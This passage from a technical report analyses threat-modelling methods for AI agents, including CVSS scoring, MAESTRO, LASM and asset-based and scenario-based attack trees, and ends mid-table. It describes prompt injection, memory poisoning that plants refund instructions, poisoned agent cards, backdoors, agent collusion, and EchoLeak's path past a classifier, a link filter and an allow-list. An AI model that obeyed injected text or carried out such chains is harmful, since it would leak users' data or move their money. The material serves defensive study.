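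A single hard precondition would have been enough, because a tie counts as high complexity. High complexity lowers the score, so this treatment of ties is the opposite of conservative for a defender, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative. In one of their own illustrations, hardening one of two easy preconditions lowers the execution score from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other exactly as before.

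The analyst can easily fix this flaw by scoring each route separately, pairing each precondition with an execution step of matching complexity, and then taking the highest score. In the example above, the easy route scores 3.89 and the two hard ones score 2.22, so the path stays at 3.89. Recalculating the hospital's prompt injection path this way doesn't change the path score in any row of the defence table. But the flaw could mislead an analyst whose tree has many difficult preconditions and one easy one.

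The paper's worked example of the full calculation also needs correcting. It calls the majority "tie-free", but one of the example's two preconditions has low complexity and the other high, which is a tie. The path's exploitability is 2.1 and the impact is 3.60, so the base score should be 5.7.

### Does CVSS suit attacks on language models?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, doubted that traditional scoring systems suit attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. Three language models scored the attacks with CVSS and three other systems, the researchers checked the models' reasoning, and the final value for each factor was an average.

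Only attack complexity varied much among the CVSS factors. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most needed no privileges or user interaction. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for telling such attacks apart. They suggested adding success rates, including the chance of succeeding over repeated attempts, and more levels for factors such as complexity. More levels would help with the hospital's guardrails.

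Their evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Ratings for a factor may rarely vary and still be accurate, because most of these attacks do consist of sending text over a network. The total scores varied more than the separate factors, ranging from 5.9 to 9.3 for the eight prompt injection attacks. Some of the variation also came from how the researchers questioned the models. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings under one of the other systems, they asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the numbers.

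In their 2026 hospital study, Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to this criticism by accepting that CVSS separates individual attacks poorly, but arguing that it can distinguish whole paths through a system. Their results only partly support this argument. The scores distinguish sets of defences on one path, but they barely distinguish the paths, because 13 of 15 branches score 7.5.

The two studies also rate indirect injection differently. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated a well-known indirect injection attack as having high complexity and requiring user interaction, which gives an exploitability of 1.62. In the hospital tree, indirect injection has low complexity and needs no user interaction, so it scores 3.89. That gap is as large as the whole effect of the hospital's best set of defences. Part of it may reflect real differences between the systems, but an analyst should keep the same ratings throughout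 a comparison and be wary of comparing scores from different studies.

CVSS version 4.0 may help somewhat. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that this version distinguishes passive from active user interaction, and scores the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems that the attack reaches. The second change suits agents, because an injected instruction often causes damage through a connected tool. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave rescoring their trees with version 4.0 to future work.

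### Exploitability is not likelihood

Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate a path's likelihood. But FIRST, the association of security response teams that owns CVSS, describes the base values as qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across environments. The chance of an attack changes as attackers' intentions and targets change.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). That share has stayed about the same even though VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

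The 1.4% needs some care because VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) compares the number of flaws published with the 495 whose exploitation was first evidenced in the first half of the year, and some of those 495 may have been published earlier. CyberScoop avoids this problem by counting only flaws published in 2025. Attackers exploited 422 of those more than 40,000 flaws that year, or about 1%. Neither figure includes attacks that nobody detected.

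Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, but by their count, too, exploitation is growing more slowly than discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025, while the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled.

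None of these percentages can be used as the likelihood of an attack on the hospital. They count a flaw as exploited if anyone has used it anywhere, which is much more common than its use against one organisation. They also cover recorded flaws in finished products, while the leaves of the hospital tree are possible weaknesses in a design. A low average doesn't guarantee that agents are safe either, since VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes agents among the AI products that attackers have already exploited.

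Exploitability is still a reasonable basis for comparing defences on a single path, because the hospital's choice of defence doesn't change who wants to try that path or why. It is a poor basis for choosing between paths. If attackers try prompt injection every week but try to replace the model only once in ten years, the hospital should usually deal with prompt injection first, even though both paths score 7.5.

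## How does a layered threat model divide an agent?

A layered threat model examines every part of a system, layer by layer, whereas an attack tree covers only the parts that somebody has connected to a bad outcome. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed a layered model for agents, called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the framework, and other researchers have since applied it to agent protocols and prototypes.

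### The seven layers

Huang numbers the layers from the model upwards and gives each a description and a list of threats.

| Layer | Contents | Two typical threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The core AI model on which the agent runs | A backdoor in the model; membership inference |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases, searchable text stores, and the software that prepares and retrieves data | Poisoned training data; theft of stored data |
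| 3. Agent Frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | Malicious code in a library; inputs that exploit weak checks |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud or local machines that run the agent | Tampered software images; an intruder moving from one machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tools for testing and monitoring the agent | Sensitive data leaking through logs; false data fed to the monitoring tools |
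| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer, including AI agents used as security tools | Poisoning a security agent's data; evading a security agent |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and business applications | Impersonating a legitimate agent; manipulating an agent into misusing its tools |

The lists contain 50 threats, 13 of them in layer 7. Huang calls layer 6 "vertical" because it cuts across the others. Its description covers security and compliance in general, but all seven of its threats concern AI agents that do security work. The booking business has no such agent, so its developer would find nothing to check in that list. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, describe the layer more simply, as the controls and compliance measures that protect the whole system.

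Prompt injection is missing from all seven lists. Huang mentions it only in a separate section on common designs, as a threat to chatbots that accept almost any input. Layer 7 includes manipulated goals and misused tools, which an attacker can achieve with an injection. But an analyst who relied on the lists could still miss the attack that matters most for the booking assistant.

### From decomposition to mitigation

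The analyst first assigns the system's components to layers and records each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. They then go through each layer's list of threats, keep those that apply, and adapt them to the system. Next they look for threats that cross layers by examining how the layers interact. After rating the likelihood and impact of every threat, they plan and implement mitigations for the most serious ones, and update the model as the system changes.

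Some mitigations apply to one layer, while others, such as system-wide monitoring, apply to all of them. Huang adds mitigations specific to AI, such as training a model on deceptive inputs so that it resists them. He tells analysts to rate risks with a risk matrix but doesn't supply one, so MAESTRO users have had to choose their own scales.

Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply-chain attacks, movement from one layer to another, privilege escalation, data leaks through another layer, and misaligned goals that spread between agents. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), reaches a running agent, and puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next update then trains the model on that data (layer 1). Separate threat lists for the three layers would describe each step but not how the steps connect.

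The category reminds the analyst to look for such connections but gives little help in finding them. Seven layers form 21 pairs, and Huang's example involves three layers at once. An independent playbook for MAESTRO, released in February 2026 according to its *Changelog* (2026), lists seven ready-made patterns on its page *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*. In one, a model invents a rule, retrieves a document that appears to support it, and uses a tool to act on it.

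### Placing the booking assistant's parts

MAESTRO was designed for systems with several agents, but the playbook's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* recommends using all seven layers for a single agent too. The booking assistant could reasonably be divided among the layers as follows.

| Layer | Parts |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | Anthropic's Claude |
| 2. Data Operations | The customer database, the assistant's memory, the workspace files |
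| 3. Agent Frameworks | OpenClaw's gateway and tool engine, the email add-on, downloaded skills |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The developer's workstation, the sandbox |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | OpenClaw's session logs |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Passwords and access keys, allow-lists, the read-only database role |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The developer, the customers, Telegram, outside web pages |

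The exercise fills some gaps in Van hamme and colleagues' attack trees for this assistant. Layer 5 includes the threat of data leaking through logs, so the developer would examine the session logs and consider the confidentiality of past conversations, which the researchers left out of their assessment. An analyst working through layers 3 and 4 has to consider OpenClaw's program code and the workstation separately, so they are more likely to think of an attack that doesn't manipulate the model, such as one through an exposed control panel.

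Some parts of an agent fit several layers. The file containing the database password is stored data (layer 2), is on the workstation (layer 4), and holds a credential (layer 6). The choice of layer matters if the developer then checks only that layer's list of threats. Huang's list for layer 2 includes the theft of stored data, but the lists for layers 4 and 6 don't include stolen passwords. A developer who put the file under Security and Compliance (layer 6), the most natural place for a password, would get no prompt to protect it. Similarly, Bishop Fox's analysis of an agent that books flights puts the agent's excessive permissions in layer 6 in one passage and in layer 4 in another.

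Prompt injection is even harder to place. A customer (layer 7) writes an email, OpenClaw (layer 3) puts the text into a prompt, and Claude (layer 1) follows it. If the assistant saves the text in its memory, layer 2 is also involved. Bishop Fox places an injection from a flight vendor's website in layer 7, while the playbook's checklist puts prompt injection in layer 1. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a cross-layer threat, because browsing agents take in untrusted text at nearly every step. That classification seems best for the booking assistant too, since the developer could put a control at any of these layers.

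### Which gaps in the older methods are real?

Huang argues that existing methods leave significant gaps when applied to agents. He writes that STRIDE doesn't cover attacks on machine learning such as data poisoning, doesn't model autonomous behaviour well, and doesn't explicitly address interactions between agents.

The objection about machine learning applies mostly to the checklist, which analysts can extend. Poisoning data is a form of tampering, and extracting a model or its training data is a form of information disclosure. Huang himself says STRIDE could serve as a starting point if analysts added categories for AI or adapted the existing ones. Bandara and colleagues added a seventh category without dividing the system into layers.

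PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages. The analyst defines the business objectives, defines the technical scope, breaks the application into components, analyses threats, analyses vulnerabilities, models attacks, and analyses risk and impact. Huang values its attention to attackers' motives and business impact, but says it lacks guidance on AI-specific weaknesses. An analyst could get much of that guidance from ATLAS when analysing threats and vulnerabilities. Huang also considers PASTA complex and resource-intensive, which is fair for a business with one developer. But MAESTRO isn't necessarily lighter, because the playbook's version has ten phases.

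Huang objects that LINDDUN focuses on privacy and so doesn't cover data poisoning, denial of service or model theft. That is a reason to use a security method alongside it, as he recommends, not a defect in a privacy method. He also suggests that analysts could extend LINDDUN with categories for machine learning, such as membership inference.

Autonomy and interaction pose more serious difficulties. Suppose several trading agents each respond sensibly to a falling price, and together they cause a crash. None of them has impersonated anyone, altered data or exceeded its permissions. A new category called "collusion" would remind the analyst that agents can do harm together. But the analyst would still have to work out which agents could do so and under what conditions, and can't do that by examining one component or data flow at a time.

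MAESTRO only partly fills this gap. Huang says older methods miss collusion and harmful competition, among other things, but neither appears in any of his seven lists. Dividing a system into layers also doesn't show who might attack it or where trust changes. Bishop Fox therefore recommends combining MAESTRO with STRIDE, which covers actors and trust boundaries. The playbook's ten phases include separate ones for STRIDE and MAESTRO. Its *Overview* says MAESTRO is probably overkill for something as simple as a single call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

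### What OWASP's guide adds

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threats from *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* to systems where several agents work together. The playbook's *Case Studies* summarises the guide's three examples, which use MAESTRO's layers and describe plausible scenarios rather than real incidents.

One example is an agent that processes expense claims. It may approve a receipt on one submission and flag the same receipt on another, because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs. It may also enforce an old policy because nobody has updated the text store from which it retrieves the rules. A second example is ElizaOS, software for agents that trade on blockchains. A faulty agent may repeat a transaction endlessly and pay a fee each time, or several agents responding separately to the market may make a token's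 price collapse. The third example is the Model Context Protocol, where an attacker might set up a fake tool server.

These examples make MAESTRO more useful by describing specific failures, several of which can happen without an attacker. They also lead to firmer advice, such as the recommendation in *Case Studies* to set hard spending limits that hold regardless of what the model does, because blockchain transactions are almost impossible to reverse. The playbook's own labels for its additional threats, T16 to T47, may not match OWASP's future numbering.

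*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares the guide with research on groups of agents. The paper proposes 17 kinds of threat and classes ten as missing from the guide and seven as only partly covered. For example, an agent meant to check other agents' work may inherit permission to do that work itself. An instruction may change slightly each time one agent passes it to another, until the last agent does something nobody requested. An attacker may split a harmful task among several agents so that none of them breaks its own rules.

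The 17 threats are meant to extend MAESTRO's taxonomy, but the table listing them doesn't assign them to layers. They came from studying how agents behave together, which suggests that a developer with several agents should trace how work passes between the agents as well as complete the layer lists.

### MAESTRO applied to agent protocols

Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol to let agents exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its abilities, its address and how to log in. Huang and Habler place the protocol mainly in layer 3. They list 14 threats across the seven layers and give two examples that cross layers. They suggest mitigations but report no tests. In one cross-layer example, an attacker's message arrives through the protocol (layer 3) and makes an agent send out sensitive data (layer 2).

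*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different list of ten threats. One is a poisoned agent card, in which the attacker hides instructions in the description of an agent's skills. Another agent reads the card to decide whether to delegate a task, and its model may follow the hidden instructions. The WhatsApp demonstration described earlier used tool descriptions in much the same way.

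Eight of these ten threats have more than one layer label. The labels also differ between the two analyses, even though Huang and Habler worked on both. A fake server that impersonates a trusted one is in layer 3 in one analysis and layer 4 in the other. In this case, an engineer would make the same changes under either label, because both analyses recommend requiring each side to prove its identity with a certificate and protecting the system that looks up internet addresses.

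*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is a much fuller analysis of AP2, a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay for things. The researchers used MAESTRO to identify 48 threats, rated eight High in at least one way of deploying the protocol, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built. AP2 protects purchases with digital signatures, but an attacker can manipulate the product catalogue or a tool's results before anyone signs, so that the signature is valid for a purchase the user didn't intend.

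That finding depends on the order of events, which MAESTRO's layers don't record. Aviv and colleagues also divided each transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping receipts, and described five ways to deploy the protocol. They grouped the threats by what each attack corrupts, not by layer.

### A network monitoring agent

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built an agent to test MAESTRO on a working system. The agent captures network traffic, measures performance, checks for signs of attack and reports to a dashboard, while a language model interprets anomalies and suggests responses. Another component uses a file of past incidents to set how long to record traffic when something looks wrong.

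Zambare and colleagues scored each of ten threats from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, then multiplied the three scores to get a risk out of 27. Exhausting the agent's resources scored 27, and poisoning its stored knowledge scored 9, the joint lowest. They then tested both threats.

They replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second to exhaust resources. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but during the replay the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere the paper describes the increase as about thirteenfold, which would mean an interval of roughly a minute and a half. The slowdown is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish its size.

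For the poisoning test, the researchers edited the incident file by hand, adding 20 false records of severe attacks. The agent then recorded traffic for longer, which produced much larger files and used more memory and processing time. The paper's text gives 34 seconds as an example of a normal recording, but no matching figure for the poisoned agent. The test doesn't show how an outsider would gain the access needed to change the file.

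MAESTRO's layers don't seem to have produced the findings, although Zambare and colleagues conclude that the tests confirm the framework's value. The paper describes the ten threats first and then assigns them to layers. STRIDE's denial-of-service and tampering categories would have pointed to both attacks. Showing what the layers contributed would require analysing the same agent without them, which nobody did.

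Two of the paper's tables give different main layers for four of the ten threats. For instance, manipulating the agent's memory is in layer 1 in one table and layer 3 in the other.

False records overloaded the agent, which is the kind of cross-layer effect that MAESTRO is supposed to help analysts anticipate. But for knowledge poisoning, both tables list expected effects on the model and the agent framework (layers 1 and 3), not on the infrastructure (layer 4), where the extra load fell. The researchers found the connection between false records and overload by running the attack.

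The test also casts doubt on the risk score. Knowledge poisoning ranked low because it had the lowest exploitability rating, but after the test the paper calls it a low-effort attack. With the highest exploitability rating, it would have scored 27 and tied for first.

### Where privacy appears

MAESTRO spreads privacy threats across several layers and has no separate layer for them. Membership inference is in layer 1, the theft of stored data and the reconstruction of training data are in layer 2, and leaks through logs are in layer 5. Privacy regulations appear in layer 6, but only as something that AI security agents might violate. MAESTRO also lists data leakage among its cross-layer threats.

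The scattered entries can be useful, since personal data leaks from different parts of a system and the developer has to fix each leak where it occurs. But they can also be hard to find. For example, Bishop Fox's flight-booking agent sends employees' details to an outside vendor while looking for a cheap ticket. The analysis puts this in layer 5, Evaluation and Observability, but an analyst looking for risks in the agent's dealings with other companies would probably start with layer 7.

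Huang and Habler's analysis of A2A goes further than the original lists by including agents that disclose personal information by mistake or process it without proper protection. Its remedies include collecting less personal data and replacing names with pseudonyms, which can protect people even from those allowed to see the records.

Nearly all of these entries concern data reaching somebody who shouldn't have it, or an organisation breaking the law. Huang says that MAESTRO expands on LINDDUN's categories, but his lists have no entry for connecting two records about the same person, or for people not knowing what happens to their data. The booking assistant's customers appear only in layer 7, as people who send it messages. The analyst has no step for considering them as the people described by the records in layer 2.

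## Can a defence at one layer stop an attack at another?

MAESTRO's layers help an analyst decide where to look for threats. A developer also has to decide where to put defences, and whether a good defence in one layer makes up for a missing one in another. Chu proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) for this purpose, and argues that a defence confined to one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The argument is valid, but it doesn't cover most prompt injection, because the text that carries an injection moves between layers.

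### Seven layers and four delays

| LASM layer | What it covers | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | A backdoor in the weights |
| Cognitive | The model's plans and reasoning during a task | A false premise that changes the plan |
| Memory | Saved notes and searchable stores of text | Memory poisoning |
| Tool Execution | Calls to tools and the results they return | Indirect prompt injection |
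| Multi-Agent Coordination | Messages between agents | A compromised agent that misleads the others |
| Ecosystem | Add-ons, tool servers and model files installed before the agent runs | A malicious tool server |
| Governance | Logs and other records that show who did what | Harm that nobody can trace |

Two parts of an agent count as separate layers only if an attack that crosses the trust boundary of one can't be detected at the other without extra monitoring, and the defences that work on one don't work on the other. Chu separates the Foundation and Cognitive layers, although they share the same weights, because training changes the weights, while an attacker can change the model's reasoning during a single task.

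LASM also sorts attacks by the delay between planting something and the harm it causes.

| Delay | When the harm occurs | Example in the booking business |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous (T1) | In the same call to the model | An email makes the assistant cancel a booking straight away |
| Session-persistent (T2) | Later in the same session | An email changes how the assistant handles the rest of the inbox |
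| Cross-session (T3) | In a later session, through memory | The assistant saves a false address for the accountant and uses it a month later |
| Not bounded by sessions (T4) | When a trigger appears, or gradually | A backdoored model misbehaves when it reads a certain phrase |

In the last class, Chu combines backdoors, which an attacker plants, with drift, in which an agent's behaviour slowly changes as it accumulates unrepresentative experience. Nobody plants anything when an agent drifts, so there is no delay to measure.

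Chu illustrates cross-session attacks with an imaginary customer-support agent. A customer attaches a receipt containing tiny text that tells the agent to approve that customer's future large refunds without checking them. The agent saves this instruction in its memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs show a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second.

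Some defences that watch one session at a time could stop such an attack, although Chu says it defeats all of them. In the first session, a filter on memory could catch the agent saving an instruction to skip checks. In the second, a rule that a person must approve refunds above $500 would stop the payment even if nobody found the poisoned note. A log covering both sessions is needed to explain the fraud afterwards, but not to prevent it.

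### What the survey counted

Chu sorted 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 into a grid of seven layers and four classes of attack delay. A paper could go in more than one cell, so there were 144 assignments. Only nine were in the six cells that combine the top three layers (Multi-Agent Coordination, Ecosystem and Governance) with the two slower classes of attack.

| | Faster attacks (T1 and T2) | Slower attacks (T3 and T4) | Total |
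|---|---|---|---|
| Lower four layers | 76 | 30 | 106 |
| Upper three layers | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 105 | 39 | 144 |

This corner of the grid is sparse mainly because researchers pay less attention to the upper layers and to slow attacks. If layer and delay were unrelated, the totals alone would predict about ten assignments in the corner. Slower attacks make up 24% of the assignments in the upper layers and 28% in the lower ones, a small difference that makes the gap less distinctive than Chu suggests. The survey also describes the threats there as the most severe, but it counts papers and doesn't score severity.

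Chu acknowledges that one author did all the coding, and reports that the corner's share stayed below 9% when a program repeatedly dropped papers or changed assignments at random. Random changes can't reveal a consistent bias, though, and one coding rule could create one. Chu put ambiguous papers in the lower layer and the faster class, which moves doubtful cases out of the corner. The selection of papers worked in the opposite direction, since Chu included 26 recent papers with few citations only because they addressed thinly covered cells.

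The survey lists no published defence for seven of the 28 cells. These are the three slower classes at the Foundation layer, T4 attacks on Tool Execution and Multi-Agent Coordination, and T3 and T4 attacks on the Ecosystem. Chu says three of the seven contain documented attacks, but the survey itself counts six papers in the cell for T4 attacks on the Foundation layer, including work on backdoors.

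An empty cell doesn't always mean that nobody has proposed a defence. The survey covers a detector for backdoored models, with a reported accuracy of 92.5% on known examples, but under the Cognitive layer. The detector is still relevant to a developer worried about backdoors.

None of the ten agent security benchmarks in the survey measured T3 or T4 attacks. As of April 2026, developers comparing defences against memory poisoning therefore had no standard test that covered both the planting of the poisoned memory and the later harm.

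### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that defences don't transfer between layers rests on three premises.

- *Separate contents*: no two layers have any content in common.
- *A confined defence*: whether the defence raises an alert depends only on the contents of its own layer.
- *A confined attack*: the attack appears only in some other layer, and leaves the contents of the defence's layer statistically unchanged.

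Let *X* be everything the defence reads, and let it raise an alert according to a fixed rule, *f*(*X*). By the last premise, *X* has the same distribution whether or not there is an attack. The result of *f*(*X*) must then have the same distribution too, so

Pr(alert, given an attack) = Pr(alert, given no attack).

Suppose a filter flags 2% of ordinary emails, and an attacker has put a backdoor in the model without changing any emails. The filter still flags 2% of them, so its alerts carry no information about the backdoor.

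The proof is correct, but it adds almost nothing to the definitions. A defence can't detect an attack that doesn't change what the defence reads. The criterion for separating the layers also assumes much of the conclusion, since two parts of an agent don't count as separate layers if the same defence works on both.

If an attack is confined to one layer, the conclusion follows without the premise that the layers have separate contents. That premise matters earlier, in the argument that real attacks are confined. In the main text, Chu assumes only that the attacker *introduces* the attack in one layer, and infers that the other layers don't change. In the appendix, Chu assumes that the attack *appears* in only one layer. An attack introduced in one layer can still appear in others, because the agent's software copies text from one place to another.

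### Text that crosses layers

A customer's email reaches the booking assistant as a tool result, becomes part of the next prompt, and may end up in memory and in later prompts. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) therefore counts tool results as model input, alongside the user's message and the conversation history.

Chu's example of a confined defence is a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The paper places this filter at the Foundation layer because it reads tokens. But a tool result also consists of tokens once it is in the prompt, so the filter can read it too. Elsewhere, the paper defines the Foundation layer as the trained weights. Under that definition the layers may well be separate, but a filter that reads tokens is not a Foundation defence.

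Chu's better point is that such filters usually check the user's message before any tool results arrive. But a developer can fix this by running the filter every time the software assembles a prompt. The filter might still miss an injection written in ordinary English, because the wording isn't improbable. It would miss the same sentence in a user's message, so the weakness is in the filter rather than in its layer.

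The survey's own table of defences doesn't fit the premises well either. Five of its 15 classes of defence cover two layers each. Input and output filtering, for example, covers Foundation and Tool Execution. According to the appendix, the theorem excludes defences that read several layers and attacks that span them. Yet Chu observes that dangerous attacks often span several layers, and all three of the survey's model attack chains do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to many of the attacks that most concern its author.

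Detecting an attack is also different from stopping it. The main text says that a confined defence can neither detect nor block an attack in another layer, but the proof concerns only alerts. The booking assistant's read-only database account, for example, detects nothing but still blocks harmful changes, whichever layer they started in. Chu similarly notes that the permissions given to an agent's tools limit the harm that jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) can do to the agent's users.

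### What the developer can still use

Some attacks are confined to one layer, at least for a while. A dormant backdoor leaves nothing unusual in memory or the logs until its trigger appears. A signature on a message between agents proves which agent sent it, but a compromised agent can still sign a harmful message. Checking that an add-on's files haven't changed doesn't show whether the web pages it fetches later are safe.

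The developer should therefore record what each defence reads, when it reads it, and which actions it can block. An entry such as "injection filter: yes" doesn't show whether the filter checks only Telegram messages or also emails, web pages and notes retrieved from memory.

Chu also recommends labelling tool results as untrusted, and argues that tool-layer defences without such labels treat only symptoms. A label is more reliable if ordinary software enforces it than if the model only sees it as a warning. For instance, the email tool could block invoices to any address that came from a customer's email.

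The survey recommends recording where each note in memory came from and restricting who can add one. It also describes a system that saves a note only if several sources agree. That system reportedly stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced the agent's throughput by about 15%, but it needs more than half of the sources to be honest. It would suit the booking business poorly, since a customer's request for step-free access usually comes only from the customer.

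### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attack moves between layers. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), from the research group Aim Labs, describes how an outsider could steal such data by sending one email. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open a link or approve anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details came out on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

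The case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, describes a chain that got past several defences. This table adds the closest LASM layers.

| Step | Closest LASM layer | Defence that the attack got past |
|---|---|---|
| An email containing hidden instructions arrives and becomes searchable | Memory | A classifier meant to recognise injected instructions |
| Copilot retrieves the email with private data, and the model follows the instructions | Tool Execution, then Cognitive | None reported |
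| The answer includes a web address that contains private data | Tool Execution | A filter that removes outside links |
| The user's software requests an image from that address automatically | No obvious layer | A list of approved web addresses |

The link filter failed because it didn't recognise one way of writing a link. The list of approved addresses failed because it included a Microsoft service that fetches outside content on request and so could carry the data to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral report no sign that anyone used the attack before the fix.

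Chu's theorem explains little of this. The classifier was meant to check the incoming text and the link filter to check the answer, so both were in the right place and still failed. A stricter list of approved addresses could have stopped the leak at the last step, even if the injection at the first step went undetected.

EchoLeak is also hard to place among the four delays. The email might sit for days until an employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it, but the leak then follows almost immediately. The delay is long if measured from when the email arrives, but close to zero if measured from when the model reads it. A defender should probably measure from arrival, because the email can be removed from then on.

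Willison (2025) describes the general pattern as a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can write, and can send data out. In an attack tree, these three conditions go under an AND node, so removing any one of them blocks this route. Copilot needs the private data to do its job, and a company can hardly stop outsiders from sending emails, so it is most practical to put a firm limit on how Copilot can send data out.

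### Finding a chain from the assets

To find such a chain before an attacker does, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel start from the system's assets and ask what an attacker could do to each one. They define eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, the results of that testing, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

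They also replace the usual "confidentiality, integrity, availability" with nine more specific capabilities. Four involve reading, ranging from inspecting a whole asset to only observing how often the system uses it. Four involve writing, ranging from changing the asset arbitrarily to "contributing", which means adding data without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

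The method traces these capabilities from one asset to another, and they usually weaken along the way. A booking customer can write anything in their own email. The assistant's prompt includes that email, so the customer can contribute to the prompt without seeing the developer's instructions. The output depends on the prompt, so the customer can also influence the output, including its requests for tools. If the assistant saves part of the output, the customer has contributed to its memory and can contribute to future prompts. Unlike LASM's theorem, this method assumes that an attack's effects spread.

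The analyst then compares these capabilities with a knowledge base that lists the minimum each attack requires. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the input to insert the trigger. If the system gives attackers both capabilities, the attack is in scope. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst adds its requirements to the knowledge base without having to examine the whole system again.

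The published matching procedure checks whether *some* vulnerability provides each capability, but not whether one attacker could use them all. An employee might be able to change the training data and a customer the input, but an attack that needs both changes works only if the two cooperate or one person can do both. The procedure also doesn't record the order of the steps. A match is best treated as a suggested AND node, which the analyst still has to test and, if the order matters, turn into a SAND node.

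In their Intel paper, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call their method the first bottom-up approach to threat modelling for AI. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, published a year earlier, also started from assets, and asked participants to recreate an expert threat model with its tool. The Intel paper applies its method to a document-search system and a programming agent, but reports no comparison with other methods.

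### Finding a chain from a scenario

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. For each place where outside text can enter, the analyst describes a concrete attack scenario and follows it through the zones, asking at each step what could go wrong and what would happen if the defences failed. The analyst then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees. In the slides for his TROOPERS talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider explains that OWASP's list covers what can go wrong, while the zones show where to look and how an attack gets from one part to the next.

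Schneider uses EchoLeak to argue that reviewing components one at a time can miss an attack. A STRIDE review might find suitable controls on the mailbox, the search system, the model and the tools, even though data can travel through all of them to an outsider. He is right that the connection between the parts needs its own review, and he accepts that STRIDE would reveal the problem if applied to the whole path. But he overstates his case by saying that every step in such an attack works as designed, because EchoLeak's injection classifier and link filter did not.

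The analyst finds the root of a tree by writing a short "evil user story" that names an attacker, a goal and the resulting harm. In one of Schneider's examples, an attacker who wrote a malicious tool server wants a developer's credentials in order to publish tampered code. The tree has four conditions under an AND node: the developer installs the server, malicious instructions reach the agent, the server can access the stored credentials, and the agent can contact an outside address.

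This tree mistakenly requires that the server can read the credentials. In its story, the agent reads them and sends them out, so the server never needs access. A developer who isolated the server but let the agent keep reading the credentials would mark the attack as blocked when it was still possible. The condition should be that the server *or* the agent can read them.

Schneider's method can find an attack chain that no catalogue contains, but only if someone in the workshop thinks of it. The asset-centred method depends less on imagination and is easier to repeat, but it can match only attacks already in its knowledge base. Schneider's method is probably better for a business with one developer and one assistant, which can work through a few good stories in an afternoon. The asset-centred method makes more sense for a company with many products that share the same models and data.

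### Putting layers into the tree

An attack tree shows which steps an attack needs. Labelling each step with its layer shows where the attacker's text is at that point, and therefore what a defence could read. Here is the false-accountant attack on the booking assistant as a SAND node with four steps.

| Step | Layer | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the customer's email | Tool Execution | Filter incoming text for instructions |
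| It saves the false address | Memory | Ask the developer to confirm new contact details |
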